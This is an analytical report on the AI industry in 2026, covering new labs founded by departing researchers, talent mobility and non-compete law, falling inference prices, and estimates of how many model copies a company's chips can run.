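| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | At least $2 billion | 17 months | About 5 months on one web-development leaderboard |
| Reflection | Google DeepMind | At least $2 billion | Unclear | Unclear; Nvidia is to buy it |
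| AMI Labs | Meta | Over $1 billion | None known | Not building a language model |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | Over $1 billion | None known | Unknown |
| Mirendil | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | $1.2 billion | None known | Unknown |
| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion | None known | Unknown |

Anthropic is the clearest success. Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other researchers left OpenAI to found it in 2021, according to Radical Ventures, an investor in AI companies. The founders included Tom Brown, lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, lead author of OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, so they knew how to train the leading language model of the time. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, and Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that the company has since gone public.

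Mistral was faster, but its first model had only 7 billion parameters and was never meant to match GPT-4. Two of its three founders had worked on Meta's Llama.

SSI's chief executive, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders, left for Meta in 2025. SSI still had no product in July 2026 (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In August, Globes reported that it had raised $7 billion and suggested that a first model might be close (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). The Economist puts the total raised at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

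Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, also lost founders. Two returned to OpenAI in January 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. The company released Inkling that July, having trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. In *Inkling* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab says the model is not the strongest available, open or closed. On a leaderboard where people compare web applications without knowing which model built them, Inkling scored 1,257, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from five months earlier, while the top model scored 1,333. The lag could be longer than five months, because a single leaderboard may overstate Inkling's ability.

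Thinking Machines drew on two Chinese models to build Inkling. Its architecture drew on DeepSeek-V3, and its post-training used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型* (箫雨, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Wall Street Journal. The Indian Express adds that the company plans not to use such outside data for its next model. Inkling is still a separate lineage, because Thinking Machines did not start from another developer's weights. But a team that included senior people from OpenAI chose to build on published Chinese work, which suggests that open releases now supply some of what a new company once had to get from its recruits.

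Reflection, founded by two DeepMind researchers, had about 320 employees when FutureSearch, a forecasting company, looked at it. In October 2026, thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #190* listed it as a company that Nvidia was to buy. Inflection, which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman helped start in 2022, was absorbed earlier. In March 2024 it released a model that, by its own account, came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Suleyman and most of the staff, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier.

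Several of the newest companies are trying alternatives to today's language models. Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start AMI Labs, which had only 12 employees when it raised more than $1 billion in early 2026, according to DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. The company aims to build "world models" that predict how physical surroundings change, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. Ineffable Intelligence, led by DeepMind's former head of reinforcement learning, David Silver, is pursuing systems that learn from feedback in simulations rather than from human text.

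Mirendil's two leaders left Anthropic in December 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. The company launched in June 2026 with $200 million and raised another $1 billion five months later, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*. On 5 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat were leaving Google to found Discovery Loop. By early December it had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page.

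### Lineages or only companies?

Of the nine developers in the table, one is at the frontier and two others have clearly established their own lineages. That is few, given that the table is biased towards success by including only companies that raised at least $1 billion. Most of the other six are too young to judge, since Anthropic took two years to release a model, though SSI has had that long.

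Published counts of new laboratories are more impressive. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 that have raised $40 billion, while The Economist, as cited by Singh, counts 29 that have raised $23 billion. The totals depend on what each source counts as a new laboratory, and Radical Ventures has a stake in the subject because it led Discovery Loop's first funding round. Fewer than 35% of the laboratories in The Economist's count had released a commercial product, and even a released product may not involve a new model. Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, was a service for customising existing models.

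Timing probably helped Anthropic as much as its founders' knowledge did. The founders left OpenAI soon after it had trained GPT-3 for about $4.6 million, when a small company could still afford a run of that size. By Radical Ventures' figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had raised $5.3 billion before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI spent about that much on R&D compute in 2024 alone. A new company that put $1 billion entirely into compute could have matched that spending for ten weeks.

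Anthropic also has revenue from customers, which thezvi puts at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is about two fifths of the total Radical Ventures says the new laboratories have raised. A company without a product has to persuade investors to fund each larger training run before it can show that the last one was worth the money.

New developers also need a supplier willing to reserve chips for them, and Radical Ventures considers this a tighter constraint than capital. SSI had raised billions of dollars before its deal with Nvidia, but needed the deal to increase its compute tenfold. Sutskever says in *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) that SSI has research worth scaling up and that a big Nvidia computer will make this possible. Thinking Machines agreed in March 2026 to install a gigawatt of Nvidia computing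 capacity.

xAI points the same way. Elon Musk started it in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading developers, then bought an enormous number of chips. Its Grok 4 performed about as well as GPT-5 two years later, though with far more training compute. Experienced people seem to be necessary for a new lineage near the frontier, but few of the companies they have founded have obtained enough compute to create one.

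### Contracts, courts and pay

Some researchers must wait before they can use what they know elsewhere. An employer that puts someone on *garden leave* keeps paying them through their notice period on condition that they don't start another job. A *non-compete clause* bars a former employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. English courts enforce these clauses if they consider them reasonable. This matters because DeepMind has its headquarters in London and, by Radical Ventures' count, has produced more founders than the other three leading developers combined.

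FutureSearch assumes waits of 6 to 12 months before recruits start in its forecasts of how many senior researchers new companies will hire. It expects some of Ineffable Intelligence's recruits to start only after August 2027. These are a forecaster's assumptions, not findings from a survey of contracts. If a researcher leaves with full knowledge of the leader's methods and waits *t* years while the leader's software improves *e*-fold a year, the methods the researcher remembers will need *e*^*t* times as much compute as the leader's latest ones.

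If *e* is 3, the old methods need 1.7 times as much compute after six months and 3 times as much after a year. If *e* is 10, the figures are 3.2 and 10. A year's wait can therefore remove much of the value of knowing a particular recipe. Judgement about failing runs or badly designed tasks should stay useful longer, and the researcher can read what other developers publish during the wait.

California law makes it much easier for researchers to change employers. It has voided nearly all non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 it has also barred employers from trying to enforce clauses signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so a researcher can leave one and start at another within days, bringing knowledge that is still current.

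Trade-secret law still bars departing employees from using confidential information, though they may use their general skills. The two are hard to separate when the information is a memory of which experiments failed. It is much easier to prove that someone took files. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to get trade secrets, including source code. OpenAI denied the allegation. California courts also generally refuse to block someone from a job merely because they could hardly avoid using a former employer's secrets there, though courts in some other states may do so. Lawsuits can therefore make a company careful about the files recruits bring, but they do much less to prevent recruits from using what they remember.

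Leading companies can instead pay people to stay. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are around twice as high after adjusting for local prices. Shares that employees receive over several years give them another reason to stay. A stock-market listing weakens this incentive for shares they already own, because employees can sell those shares and leave with the money. Anthropic's listing is too recent to show whether many will do this.

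If a company limits its full training recipe to a few people, most departing employees can reproduce only the part they worked on. A group from different teams can carry more, as Anthropic's founders did. SSI guards its research so closely that its joint announcement with Nvidia describes Nvidia's access to it as "rare". The laser builders were more open, letting visitors in and answering their questions, but Collins found that they did not volunteer information.

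### Movement in both directions

Know-how also moves back to the leading developers. Epoch AI notes that researchers have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, but people also move from developers with little compute to those with much more, especially from universities to companies. It doubts that this exchange and other forms of copying can together make up for a tenfold compute gap. The two Thinking Machines founders who returned to OpenAI took with them whatever the company had learned in its first year. When Microsoft hired Inflection's staff, it gained a team that had just trained a model near the frontier.

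Leading AI companies also keep ties with researchers who leave. Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, provides its cloud computing and plans to collaborate with it on research, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026). Google also invested in Mirendil, and Meta expects to work with AMI Labs. A new developer with such a partner may have its own lineage but still depend on a leading company for compute. It may also share some of its discoveries with its founders' old employer.

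Fewer AI researchers and developers are now moving to the United States, where most of the leaders in AI are based. The number has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index. These figures imply that the number was still about 55% of its 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the total fall came in the last year.

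The accompanying chart shows net flows of people who publish AI papers or file patents. If the 89% fall is also a net figure, some of it could come from more people leaving the United States, not just fewer arriving. The data could also miss staff at secretive companies who neither publish nor file patents. Stanford HAI still finds that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, so the fall has slowed its gains without reversing them.

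Few researchers seem to move directly from American companies to Chinese developers. Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the backgrounds of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, while nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions. Most of these researchers therefore can't have learned to train large models by working at OpenAI or Google in the United States. They learned from publications, colleagues and training DeepSeek's own models.

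DeepSeek's researchers can take their experience to other Chinese companies. Luo Fuli, who worked on DeepSeek-V2, joined Xiaomi in 2025 to lead development of its MiMo models. Xiaomi already had the money and customers that most new American AI companies lack.

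## How fast the price of running a model falls

A company that cannot train a model can pay to use one, and that has become much cheaper. In November 2022, a million tokens from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20. By October 2024, Google was charging $0.07 for a million tokens from Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which scored 75% on a general-knowledge test where GPT-3.5 scored 65%. These figures come from Epoch AI, which averages the prices of input and output tokens, giving input three times the weight of output. The price fell about 285-fold in under two years, or roughly 20-fold a year.

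The price a customer pays for tokens can move separately from the provider's cost of producing them, because the provider can keep its savings as profit or sell at a loss to win customers.

### What a token costs to produce

Most of the cost of a token is the chip time needed to produce it, so

price per token = (cost of a chip per hour / tokens per chip per hour) × markup.

To write each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes most of the time when it serves only one user. Suppose a model has 35 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in total, and the chip reads 3,500 gigabytes a second and rents for $2 an hour. The chip can write 50 tokens a second, at a cost of about $11 per million. The table makes successive changes to this invented example.

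| Change, added to those above it | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One user at a time | 50 | $11.11 |
| 20 users at once | 1,000 | $0.56 |
| 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 | 2,000 | $0.28 |
| An equally capable model half the size | 4,000 | $0.14 |
| A chip that is 50% faster for the same rent | 6,000 | $0.09 |

The example leaves out the model's calculations and the memory each user's conversation takes up, both of which eventually limit how many users can share a chip.

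*Batching*, or serving many users at once, saves the most here because the chip reads the parameters once to generate a token for every user in the batch. But the provider needs enough customers to fill the batch, and demand varies during the day. DeepSeek charges $1.19 per million output tokens at peak hours and $0.59 at other times for its V4.1 Flash model, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*.

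*Quantisation* means storing parameters in fewer bits. It reduces the data the chip must read, but rounding the numbers too coarsely makes the model worse.

Smaller models can now do what only large ones used to do. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, cost $60 per million tokens in late 2021 and scored 44% on the general-knowledge test. In September 2024, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters scored 64% and cost $0.08. Developers can make such a model by distilling a frontier model's reasoning, as Epoch AI points out, or by training a small model on far more data than its size would normally justify. The second method moves part of the cost from running the model to training it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A follower short of training compute may therefore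 be unable to make the cheapest model of a given capability, even if it knows how.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, reduce computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. The provider still needs enough memory for all of them, and a large batch of users will together need most of the experts. These designs therefore suit providers with many chips and many customers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that many of the best-value open-weight models at moderate and high cost were mixture-of-experts models. Dense models, which use every parameter for every token, were still cheaper at the lowest levels of accuracy. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so their design may not explain all the difference.

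*Caching* matters most for agents, which carry out a task in many steps and resend the whole conversation to the model at each one. The provider can store its earlier calculations and charge less for text it has already processed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of programming tasks at the list prices of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Cached text made up 90% to 94% of the tokens but only 27% to 38% of the bill, because it cost a tenth as much as new input. Without that discount, the same work would have cost 3.4 to 4.4 times as much. Output was under 4% of the tokens but at least half of the bill.

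### How much is margin?

Providers rarely publish their costs, so researchers have to infer them from prices. Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open-weight models, because any company with enough chips can host one and competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They divided the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to nearly sevenfold, so inference may be improving at about the pace of the slower estimates for training, or considerably faster.

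Prices fell faster for closed models than for open-weight ones, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to competition reducing margins. They estimate that competition lowered prices less than better algorithms did. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* also reports slower falls for open-weight models, and suggests that cheap open models may have forced down the prices of closed ones around May 2024. These comparisons are indirect evidence, and they assume that margins stayed the same for the companies hosting open-weight models. Epoch AI also looked for shrinking margins and found no clear evidence of them. When OpenAI cut GPT-3's price from $60 to $20 in September 2022, for example, outsiders could not tell whether it had found a cheaper way to run the model or accepted less profit.

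### Price at a fixed score

Epoch AI measured the trend beyond GPT-3.5 by taking scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks and finding the cheapest model that matched each score at each date. It fitted a line to the prices for each score, as Scher did with training compute, and found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The median was 200 when the analysis used only data from January 2024 onwards. The newest model included came out in February 2025.

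Some of the steepest rates come from very short periods. Matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 that December. That 62-fold fall in seven months is equivalent to more than 1,000-fold a year, although prices didn't keep falling at that rate for a full year.

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because these models write so many more tokens that their price per token is misleading. Gundlach and colleagues included them by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is the number of tokens each model used multiplied by the lowest price per token anyone charged. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They attribute getting a lower figure than Epoch AI to counting tokens, starting later and having almost ten times as many models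 per benchmark. The rate still varied a lot with capability. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

METR (2026) calls this kind of measure "expenditure at fixed score", the least a user can spend to reach a chosen score. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report for Epoch AI by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, applies it across models on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. OpenAI's o3 needed about $0.30 per question to get 81% of GPQA Diamond right. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

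Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* puts the average fall at 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Studies that follow newer achievements should therefore find faster falls. But the slowdown was clear on only three of the five benchmarks. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors arrive, but they did not test this.

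Developers may also have trained cheap models specifically to pass these tests. Few customers switch to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one comes out, so most save less than these rates imply.

### An index for the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asked how prices had changed across the market, not only for the cheapest models. The method is the one economists use for computers, whose quality also changes every year. It fits

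log *p* = α + βθ + δ_t

to the posted prices, where *p* is a model's price per token, θ is its capability estimated from many benchmarks, β is how much more buyers pay for extra capability, and δ_t is the price level in month *t* at constant capability.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the capability-adjusted price, δ_t, fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), far slower than a 13-fold decline. The average posted price rose about 7% a year, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for about the same money. The prices of models already on sale fell only 7% a year, so a customer who stayed with one model saved little.

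The result depends heavily on which months the study includes, because half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 models entered the data. Starting the study one month later reduces the yearly fall to 35%. On the central estimate, prices at constant capability did not fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu's three series for the price of a completed task differ even in direction. The series starting in April 2025 rises 36% a year, the one starting in September 2025 rises 120%, and the one starting in March 2026 falls 38%. The series use somewhat different methods, and none of the trends is statistically distinguishable from zero. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The November revision of the paper withdraws the per-task result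 that the first version reported.

Zhu's figures don't refute Emberson and Roodman's, since the per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier. But averaging across the market explains at most part of the disagreement, because in Zhu's data the cheapest model above a fixed capability also became only 37% to 57% cheaper per token each year, depending on the level. Newer models may reach a given score with fewer tokens, which a price per token would not reflect.

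| Source | Period | What the study follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Up to February 2025 | Cheapest price per token at a fixed score | 50-fold median; 200-fold since January 2024 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman, via Pplware | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 13-fold |
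| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Price per token across the market at constant capability | 1.7-fold |

For a buyer willing to switch models, the most useful estimate is that prices fall 5-fold to 13-fold a year, because the studies behind that range count the tokens and cover the reasoning models people now use.

Prices have not fallen similarly for customers who always want the best model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models by market tier instead of capability. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, but flagship prices showed almost no trend.

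### Cheaper tokens, longer answers

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and the number of tokens has often grown faster than the price has fallen. In the earlier comparison of training compute, the newer Alibaba model wrote seven times as many tokens as the older one on the same tests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. Higher spending on inference accompanied about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI once spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

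Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, now publishes a cost per task, which is the total cost of running its Intelligence Index, including cached input, divided by the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) shows why this is useful. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-priced line, but Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than its predecessor. Without promotional pricing, a task would cost more than with Opus 4.8, which scored higher and belongs to the more expensive Opus line.

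Newer models sometimes write less. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, but Artificial Analysis still found it about 20% more expensive to run. Customers can also choose how long a model works on a problem. On one test of office tasks, Claude Opus 5 produced around eight times as many output tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, according to Artificial Analysis.

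The best score is therefore still expensive, while slightly lower ones are much cheaper. Artificial Analysis published these figures in July 2026:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |

Gaining the last point on the index raised the cost 2.6-fold, and gaining the last nine points raised it 13-fold. Eight days earlier, a score near the frontier had cost two to three times as much.

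### The price war of late 2026

On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek released an updated V4.1 Flash that wrote shorter answers. Its per-token list prices stayed the same, starting at 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). In DeepSeek's own tests, the average cost of a programming task fell about 60%, from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 yuan (about $0.20), as UDN's *DeepSeek 新模型更便宜* reports. The drop probably reflects a real saving, since shorter answers take less chip time.

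Prices on the OpenRouter marketplace are harder to interpret. The listed price of V4.1 Flash fell 83% in a day on 15 November, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises R1 0528 prices, cuts V4.1 Flash prices* (2026). The cost of running a model does not fall that much overnight. Other companies can host DeepSeek's open-weight models, so the change may have come from a cheaper host rather than from DeepSeek. Some price changes also reverse quickly. The input price of the older V4 Flash nearly tripled on 3 December and returned to its previous level the next day, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026).

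Some providers have also raised prices. A tracker found in October that Alibaba's price for V4 Flash output had risen from $0.40 to $1.32 per million tokens. Alibaba had not explained or confirmed the change, according to Under30CEO's *LLM API Pricing Climbs as Alibaba Lifts DeepSeek Rates*.

American companies have had to respond. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. Chinese models still received about 48% of requests on OpenRouter in the second week of October, compared with 40% for the three American companies combined. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most.

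### What cheap inference does for a follower's training

Followers use inference to make training data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of examples to turn Alibaba's models into reasoning models. Generating that much text would cost $80,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $20 per million output tokens, and about $2,400 at V4.1 Flash's off-peak price. A trillion tokens would cost $20 million at Sol's price and $590,000 at Flash's. The cheaper model's text may be worse, but a follower can generate several answers to each question, check them and keep only the correct ones.

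Batching, lower precision and mixture-of-experts designs also make reinforcement learning cheaper, because they reduce the cost of generating the model's many attempts at each problem. Market prices matter less here because the follower normally generates these attempts with its own model, on chips it owns or rents.

The effect on the whole training budget may still be modest. Suppose a follower spends 80% of its compute budget on pre-training and 20% on reinforcement learning, and four fifths of the reinforcement learning share goes to writing attempts. If writing attempts became ten times cheaper, the follower would save about 14% of its total budget. A developer that starts from existing weights and does only reinforcement learning would save a much larger share.

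Cheap inference doesn't give a follower the chips for a large pre-training run, the outputs a leader refuses to sell, or the reasoning a leader hides. Leaders get the same savings, usually on a larger scale.

Falling prices also reduce what a follower can earn. If the price of a new capability falls 66% a quarter, a follower that reaches it six months after the leader can charge only about 12% of the original price. At the average rate of 47% a quarter, it can charge 28%. The follower may have spent less on training, but it must recover that money by selling tokens at much lower prices, and its next model will probably cost more to train. Leaders face the same decline on their older models, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* expresses doubt that even they can make large profits from such a short advantage. But a leader can charge the higher price for a few months, while most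 followers have to find the money for their next training run elsewhere.

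## How many copies of a model cheap inference allows

The savings that make tokens cheaper also let the same chips run more copies of a model at once. A copy here means one stream of work, such as an agent fixing a bug or a chatbot answering a customer. *Counting AGIs*, an essay about how many human-level AI systems their first developer could run, uses a simple relation:

copies running at once = usable inference compute / compute per copy.

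Writing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter. The compute per copy, in operations per second, is therefore

2 × active parameters × tokens per second.

### An upper bound

Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. One copy then needs 5 × 10¹² FLOP a second. A chip that delivers 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second can run 40 copies, and 100,000 of these chips can run 4 million. The true number would be lower, because this calculation ignores memory limits.

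The example assumes a fairly modest chip speed, about a tenth of the Nvidia H100's peak, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, also assumes that OpenAI used about a tenth of its chips' capacity when serving customers in 2024, because separate requests are hard to batch.

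If inference became five times as efficient, for example because a model with 10 billion active parameters could do the same work, the 100,000 chips could run 20 million copies, or 20,000 chips could run the original 4 million. A developer could also use the whole gain to run a model that needs five times as much compute per token, which would leave the number of copies unchanged.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly gain in inference efficiency to better algorithms. At that rate, a fivefold gain takes about a year and a half. Prices fall faster because chips also get cheaper and profit margins thinner, but those changes don't help a developer get more from the chips it already has.

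More copies may not finish more work, either. If each token cost a fifth as much to produce but each task took seven times as many tokens, as with the newer of the two Alibaba models, the same chips would complete about 30% fewer tasks.

### Copies on the chips that trained the model

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could have run on the chips that trained it. According to *Counting AGIs*, he divided 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training by 115 days to get about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. He assumed that GPT-4 had 500 billion parameters and so needed 10¹² FLOP per token. The chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies writing 10 tokens a second each. At 50 tokens a second each, the same chips would support 60,000 copies.

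The model's size cancels out of this calculation. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as producing text does, so chips that trained a model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds can produce up to 3*D*/*T* tokens a second if they run as efficiently as they did in training. Davidson expected ten times as many copies with each new generation because he assumed developers would use ten times as much training data. That gave him 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

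Other forecasts are similar or higher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 that the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, given the clusters he expected by about 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested developers might run the equivalent of 100 million human workers. He assumed that algorithmic improvements would keep the cost per token roughly constant as models became more capable, whereas Davidson assumed it would rise with model size.

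### Memory and speed

For each token, a chip also has to read the model's parameters and a record of each copy's conversation from memory. In Dean's figures, an H100 reads about 3,600 gigabytes a second, or 72 gigabytes in the time the example allows for each token. A 50-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits takes up 50 gigabytes. If the chip reads all of it for each token, it has time to read another 22 gigabytes, or about half a gigabyte for each of the 40 conversations. Agents with long histories may need more than this, so the chip could run fewer of them at once.

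Running each copy faster also reduces the number of copies that can run at once. Dean works through a case with 1,000 hypothetical 2027 chips, each equivalent to 100 H100s, and a model of 10 trillion parameters. The chips can run 440,000 copies, as many as their memory holds, at 45 tokens a second each. If the developer instead spreads each instance of the model over ten chips and gives it only ten conversations, the chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output falls by 93%.

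Little public data exists on actual serving throughput, so the upper bound is hard to test. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 1.5 million tokens a second, or the output of 31,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second without pause.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. If a third of them were serving customers, which is Dean's guess for 2024 as a whole, each of those produced about 45 tokens a second, or roughly one copy per chip. The formula gives four copies per chip, using Davidson's guess at GPT-4's size and the chip speed from the example.

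This comparison suggests dividing the upper bound by about four, so 100,000 chips would run around a million copies of the example model. The comparison is very rough because Altman's figure counts only the words the models wrote. Reading customers' text also takes compute, and some chips sit idle when demand is low.

Dean's own estimate for 2024 is higher, at about 2 trillion tokens a day from 75,000 H100s, or roughly 300 tokens a second per chip, half of them input. This estimate is a weak check on the formula because Dean calculated it from an assumed chip utilisation and then compared it with Altman's figure scaled up by guesswork.

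### Reported populations

Anthropic has published one of the few counts of agents at work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number for the whole company at over 30,000. Neither figure includes the copies that serve Anthropic's customers.

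An agent may not be writing the whole time it is working. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. The agents probably spent some of that time reasoning and some waiting for programs to run.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. At one million copies per 100,000 chips, 30,000 copies of the example model would need 3,000 chips. Anthropic doesn't disclose Claude's size, but even if Claude needed 20 times as much compute per token, 30,000 copies would need 60,000 chips, or about 5% of Anthropic's total. The company could run many more internal agents if it took chips from experiments, training or customers.

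| Population | Tokens per second | Copies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on the chips that trained it | 3 million | 300,000 at 10 tokens a second | Davidson's calculation |
| All OpenAI models, February 2024 | 1.5 million | 31,000 at 50 tokens a second | Converted from Altman's word count |
| Anthropic's most-used internal platform, August 2026 | Unknown | About 30,000 agents | Company figure |
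| A leading company's research agents, early 2027 | 69 million | 300,000 at 230 tokens a second | Dean's forecast |

Dean expected the leading company to run its research agents on 6% of its compute, equivalent to 400,000 H100s. The forecast of 69 million tokens a second is based on memory speed, and it looks too high given the number of operations required. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, that rate would take 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a second, about 1.7 times the combined 8-bit peak of 400,000 H100s. Reaching that rate would require chips that calculate at lower precision and are almost never idle.

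Agent use has grown quickly since Anthropic's count. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Some of the increase may come from longer tasks or more expensive models, so the number of agents could be growing more slowly. Doubling every month would mean about a 4,000-fold increase in a year, and OpenAI's supply of chips could not support that pace for long.

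### One lineage, many copies

Four million copies of one model can give different answers, but they all share that model's faults, which limits how well they can check each other's work.

Suppose a model checking code misses 10% of security flaws. Three such checkers would together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent. But three copies of the same model may overlook the same kinds of flaw, and could together miss nearly 10%. Checkers from different lineages should do better, although they may share some faults if their developers used similar data or trained one model on another's outputs.

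A shared fault is easier to correct when one company runs every copy, because the company can retrain the model and replace all of them. With an open-weight model, everyone running it has to decide whether to install the corrected version.

A follower can own a lineage and still run far fewer copies of it than the leader runs of its own model. At the example's upper bound of 40 copies per chip, a follower with 2,000 chips could run 80,000 copies, while a leader with 100,000 chips could run 4 million. Efficiency gains that both receive would keep the leader's advantage at 50 to 1. The follower can narrow that gap only by getting more chips or by making a model that needs less compute than the leader's.

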